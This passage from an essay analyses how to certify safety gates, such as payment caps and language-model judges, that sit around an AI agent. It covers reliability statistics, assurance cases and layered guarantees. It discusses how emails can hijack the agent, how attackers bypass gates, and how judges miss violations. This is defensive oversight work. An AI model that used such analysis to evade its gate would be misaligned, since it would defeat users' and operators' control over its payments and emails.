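| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft at last report | Function and process | Left to the safety standard used with it | Depends on that standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Process and safety argument | No general rate | Depends on the manufacturer and regulator |
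| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due December | Process and performance | Depends on the aircraft's safety assessment | Aviation authority |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Process and performance | No general rate | Aviation authority, once adopted |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Safety component or machine | None | Notified body, for learning safety components |
| AI Act standards | In preparation | Process and system | None in the Act | Depends on the product |
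| AARM | Version 1.0 | Function and record | None | The group that maintains it |
| TRACE | Published | Record | None | Whoever verifies the record |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published | Process | None | Accredited certification body |

### State laws on AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

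Even if a law required such audits, they would cover a gate only if the model's developer counted the gate among its own safeguards. They would not cover a payment gate built by a company that buys access to the model, although that gate controls whether payments go through.

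## The evidence a certifier would need for an AI action gate

A certifier approving the assistant's gate today would have no single standard to follow, because the documents on machine learning are mostly drafts. They would have to decide what evidence to ask for. A failure rate is a natural request, but testing can demonstrate a low enough rate for only some parts of the gate.

### Three divided by the number of tests

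A demand is an occasion on which the gate has to give the right answer. Suppose a gate handles *n* independent demands without a failure, and let *p* be its probability of failure on each. The chance of such a clean record is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n*.

To support a claim that a gate fails at most once in 10,000 demands, a certifier needs about 30,000 test demands without a failure. If the gate fails once during the test, the number rises to about 47,000. Similarly, a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

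Even a low error rate matters when many copies of an assistant are running. If an assistant makes ten payments a day and its gate gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, the gate will make an error about every three years. Across a million such assistants, the gates would make 1,000 errors a day.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.32 years of testing, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days.

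The cap's policy engine fits this exception well. If the assistant proposes ten transfers a day and the target is one wrong decision in a billion hours, the tester needs about 1.25 billion correct decisions. At 16 microseconds each, the combined median time of Cedar's Rust program and its Lean model, the test would take less than six hours. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all, and the cap looks like another such case.

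This result requires a way to determine whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out. A second program can do this for the cap, provided it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. The test inputs must also resemble those in actual use, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A billion ordinary household payments would probably not include the 21-million-euro proposal that made the faulty engine's sum wrap round, but an attacker needs to find only one such input.

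A company could label 30,000 rule-breaking emails to test the judge, which would take about 500 hours at a minute each. But a judge that misses 5% of violations would miss about 1,500 of them. A larger test would measure that rate more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

### Debugging, voting and good records

Correcting each failure as it appears can take too long to bring a program to the ten-hour target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If later corrections helped at the same rate, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last bug would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and correcting them helps less. A correction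 can also introduce a new fault.

Another approach is to have several programs vote. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for all the programs, and the same reasoning applies to judges. "I'll be at St Mary's on Thursday" could get past several judges because none of them recognises St Mary's as a hospital. An experiment can disprove independence, but it can't confirm it at very low failure rates, because simultaneous failures would be too rare to observe.

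A good record helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no other information who sees a program run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another *t*. For a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects, they estimate the probability of another success as

*(n + 1)/(n + 2)*.

Ten successes out of ten give a probability of 11/12 that the next attempt will succeed. Combining this record with a long failure-free test increases confidence, but not dramatically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

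Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem. The transfer cap is a reasonable candidate.

### A simple engine beside a complex agent

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to use a proof in calculating failure rates. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults, so its engineers claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect.

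In the assistant, the agent can serve as channel A if its prompt forbids payments above the cap, and the policy engine is channel B. An excessive payment needs both to fail. Let *p_A* be the probability that the agent fails on a randomly selected demand, and *p_B* the probability that the engine is imperfect. Then

*P(both fail on that demand) ≤ p_A × p_B*.

The engine can fail only if it is imperfect, and whether it is imperfect is fixed before a demand arrives. Given the probability that the agent fails on a random demand and the probability that the engine is imperfect, an agent failure is no evidence about whether the engine is perfect, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. This doesn't require assuming that the two channels fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted. If the agent proposes an excessive payment on 1% of demands and the engine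 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the probability that an excessive payment gets through on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

However, the assessor doesn't know either probability for certain. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, notes that the assessor's beliefs about them will usually be related. Suppose the developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, *p_A* is 10⁻⁴ and *p_B* is 10⁻³, and if they are careless, both are 100 times higher. Multiplying the two averages gives about 1 in 3,900, but the correct figure, the average of the products, is about 1 in 2,000.

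Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation. Failure is judged against the critical claims in the assurance case rather than the specification, which can itself be wrong. If the critical claim is that no person receives more than 500 euros a day, an engine that totals payments by account is imperfect even if it meets its specification, because a person can have several accounts.

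An attacker changes the calculation because *p_A* describes random demands. Someone who has found an email that always hijacks the agent can send it every time, which raises *p_A* to 1 and the bound to *p_B*, 100 times higher in the example. But a perfect engine doesn't fail on any demand, so the probability that any attack ever gets an excessive payment past the engine is at most *p_B*, however many attempts the attacker makes.

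This works only if "perfect" covers hostile inputs too. An engine with a fault that affects one demand in a billion is almost as good as a perfect one when demands are random, and Zhao and colleagues extend their analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel. But an attacker who knows about the fault can make the engine fail every time. The bound also doesn't cover payments that bypass the engine, and it assumes that refusing is safe.

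A very small *p_B* is hard to justify. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes basing the estimate on experience with earlier, similar systems. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor would need 998 similar engines, all known to be perfect, to justify a *p_B* of 1 in 1,000. No such record exists for gates on AI agents. A machine-checked proof is better evidence than a count of earlier projects, but no formula converts it into a probability.

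### The assurance case and its critics

An assurance case uses an argument to connect evidence that a certifier can't add together as numbers, such as a proof, a laboratory test and an inspection of passwords. It begins with a claim, such as "the assistant pays no recipient more than 500 euros a day", and divides it into smaller claims about the policy, the engine, the facts, mediation and refusal. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is enough.

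British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Developers of the most capable AI models have recently adopted them in their safety policies. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues criticised this work for using the method's name without much of its substance.

They object mainly that these cases tend to justify a finished model. An engineer calls an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. A case that starts just before release can amount to saying that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. They also find the hazard analysis thin. One framework counts only harms that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard.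 Another supports a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no argument. The result can be "paper safety", in which a document confirms a decision already made.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing such cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper case includes collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system is retired.

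Their comparison with aircraft engines only partly works for a language model, because nobody can trace a training decision to a later behaviour as an engineer can trace a blade's thickness to its strength. They accept that many quantitative methods, including formal ones, will be hard to apply to such models. Their criticism applies fully to a gate, because engineers can start from the harms and choose the cap, the separation of credentials and the fallback to prevent them. A developer who adds a gate to a finished agent and then looks for arguments in its favour misses the chance to design it this way.

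### Adding up guarantees across layers

If several parts of a system each have a probabilistic guarantee, the certifier needs to know what they guarantee together. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) describes a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. The operational layer then detects that one room is closed for a clinical procedure and blocks that visit. During the visits, the functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

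Each layer's contract is that it provides its guarantee with a certain probability if its assumption holds. The user layer's guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, and so on down the chain. Bensalem and colleagues claim that at least three layers are needed because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. But they treat a single component that performs all three checks as containing the three-stage structure, so the claim is partly a matter of definition. A payment gate at the execution boundary already has the request, the policy and the current balance when it decides.

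Let *p_U*, *p_O* and *p_F* be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The simplest bound is

*P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2*.

With 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, this gives 0.92. It holds however the failures are related. A more informative calculation measures each later layer only on runs where the earlier guarantees held, and multiplies the results. If these rates are 0.99 and 0.995, the probability is

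*0.95 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.936*.

The paper also offers an intermediate bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to the simplest bound. As printed, this isn't valid. Suppose all three layers use the same language model and fail together 10% of the time, but never otherwise. Each pair then fails together with a probability of 0.1, and the formula gives

*0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 1*.

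The true probability of safety is 0.9. The formula counts the triple failure too many times. Adding only two-thirds of the pairs' total corrects this, because a triple failure can't be more likely than the least likely pair, which makes up at most a third of that total.

Bensalem and colleagues say that shared failures make their bounds too pessimistic. This is true of the simplest bound because every layer in their chain has to work, so fewer runs fail when failures coincide. Shared failures have the opposite effect on redundant layers. If either of two judges can block an email and each misses 5% of violations, together they miss 0.25% if their errors are independent and 5% if their errors are identical. A certifier therefore has to know whether the correlated layers are chained or redundant.

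The paper provides a structure for evidence that nobody can yet fully collect, and it leaves three main problems open. First, an agent's successive steps depend on each other, so standard methods for independent samples don't give valid estimates of the layers' probabilities, and the uncertainty grows as the layers combine. Second, the guarantees are meant to weaken gradually when conditions drift, but nobody has a suitable measure of how much two plans differ in meaning. Third, the architecture covers only one agent, although a second agent could mislead that agent with messages that contain no harmful instruction.

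### The assistant's file

Suppose the developer wants a certificate that the assistant in one installation obeys its three rules, which cover the transfer cap, revoked access and personal data. The certifier would need a file with nine items.

The hazard analysis comes first because it can change the rules. An attacker who hijacks the agent could take 10,000 euros in a day by sending 500 euros to each of 20 accounts, without breaking the per-transfer cap. An analyst who starts with "the user loses her savings" will probably notice this, while one who starts with the written rule may not. The remedy is a limit on the daily total or a list of approved recipients. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, which records each hazard and the response to it, and a named risk owner who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Developers can produce this analysis today, though they can't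 prove that it is complete.

To produce the reviewed policy, people other than its author check every term against the hazards. They have to decide which time zone defines the day and at which step a revocation takes effect. A solver can help by searching for outcomes that the policy permits but nobody wants, such as 10,000 euros leaving the account in one day. This evidence can be produced now for the cap and revocation. For personal data, reviewers can agree on examples but not on a definition that works for every email.

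The proofs should cover the program that runs, and the file should list their assumptions. The cap's proof assumes that sums can't overflow, that the check and the reservation happen in one step, and that the bank's record and the clock are right. Each assumption needs its own evidence elsewhere in the file. The seL4 project completed a much larger proof, so this one is feasible today. The judge has no specification to prove anything against.

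Tool qualification gives the certifier grounds to trust the proof checker, the compiler and the solver. DO-330's levels would determine how much of this evidence an aircraft needs, but no such rule applies to a household assistant. The developer could confirm the proofs with a separately written checker and test the compiled engine instead of relying on the compiler. Both are possible today, but few developers of assistants would choose to pay for them.

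Mediation tests need an inventory of every credential that can send money or email, along with the results of attempts to bypass the gate. The rule of three can't turn a tester's 30,000 failed attempts into an upper limit on the chance of a bypass, because they aren't a random sample of what an attacker will try. A statement from the bank that only the executor's key can start a payment would be stronger evidence, because the bank controls every route to the money. The same assurance is harder to get for email because the user has a webmail page open. Today an operator can therefore produce good evidence for payments in one installation on one date, and weaker evidence for email.

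The file must report how often the judge misses violations and how often it blocks acceptable emails, with the number of examples behind each rate and separate figures for hospital appointments and phone numbers. If the judge misses nothing in a test, the test must contain at least 59 violations to support a 5% upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%. The file should also record how often the agent drafts emails that should be blocked.

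*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority fix the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs before anyone tests a system. This would stop developers from choosing a limit that their judge happens to meet. The paper's testing method is less suitable, because it excludes deliberate attacks and its formal guarantee requires normally distributed scores, a condition that often fails when the inputs are texts with typing errors. The paper gives the example of a 10⁻⁹ target for a car's braking system and proposes Hoeffding's inequality for calculating the sample size. By that inequality, estimating a probability to within 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, or over 70,000 years of testing at a million images a second. Developers can measure a judge's ordinary error rates today, but they can't show that the same rates will hold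 against an attacker.

The fallback analysis states what happens after each kind of refusal. For a blocked payment, a message promising the money the next day would be enough, with a note of any late fee. Developers can already produce this analysis for payments. Blocked emails are harder because the harm depends on what the email was for. If the assistant is trying to tell a plumber that the kitchen is flooding, the damage from a false block grows by the hour.

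In the independent assessment, someone with no stake in the result examines the whole file and repeats some of the tests. A security laboratory or a functional safety assessor could review the engine today. An operator can also commission a report on the whole gate, but that report isn't a certificate, because no authority has a finished standard for a gate with a language-model judge.

Incident reporting can only begin once the assistant is in use, but the procedure has to exist beforehand. It should cover bypasses, harmful refusals and misses. Misses are the hardest to find because an email that the judge wrongly allows looks like any other, so somebody has to read a sample of the allowed emails, with the user's permission. If one in 1,000 of them contains personal data that should have stayed private, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 90% chance of finding none. An operator can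 set up this procedure today, but it will take a long time to produce informative results.

### When something changes

The file describes one version of the gate in one installation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking every claim in an assurance case to the model, proof or measurement that supports it. While the system runs, monitors check the assumptions behind the claims and reopen a claim if one of its assumptions fails. After an update, an impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones, taking cost and risk into account.

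They have built only the design-time part and tried it on a scenario where a robot inspects a nuclear store. Their software automatically regenerates parts of the argument when one verification tool's results change, but people still have to link the other tool's results. The monitoring and the impact analysis are still only proposed. For the assistant, an impact analysis could look like this.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still holds |
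|---|---|---|
| The agent's language model | How often it proposes violations, how it reacts to refusals, and the judge's error rates on its emails | The cap's proof, which covers any proposal |
| A new tool, such as a web browser | Hazard analysis, mediation tests and perhaps the policy | The cap's proof, for payments that still reach the gate |
| A cap of 600 euros instead of 500 | Hazard analysis and policy review | A proof written for any value of *c*, and the mediation tests |
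| A rolling 24-hour limit instead of a daily one | Policy review, the proof and the engine's tests | Mediation tests |
| The judge's language model | The threshold and both error rates | Everything about the cap, if the judge runs separately |

The first row gives the best practical argument for a simple policy engine. Bensalem and colleagues say that the probabilities for their layers would have to be re-estimated each time a provider replaces the language model, but the proof of the cap would still hold.

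A developer can reuse labelled emails to renew the judge's evidence, but the emails become less informative with repeated use. Suppose a team tries 20 judges on the same 59 violations, and each judge misses 5% independently of the others. The chance that at least one judge catches all 59 is about 63%, and the team may then choose a judge that was merely lucky. The assessor should therefore keep some emails that the developer never sees. A new judge from another provider also creates a new hazard, because the provider's computers may receive every draft email, including the personal data that the rule is meant to protect.

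Some changes happen outside the software. If the plumber opens a second account, only a monitor that checks for new accounts would reopen the claim about the cap. A provider may also update a hosted model without changing its name. The operator can ask for a fixed version and regularly rerun a set of test emails to detect changes. If the provider doesn't offer fixed versions, the error rates in the file may be those of a judge that is no longer running.
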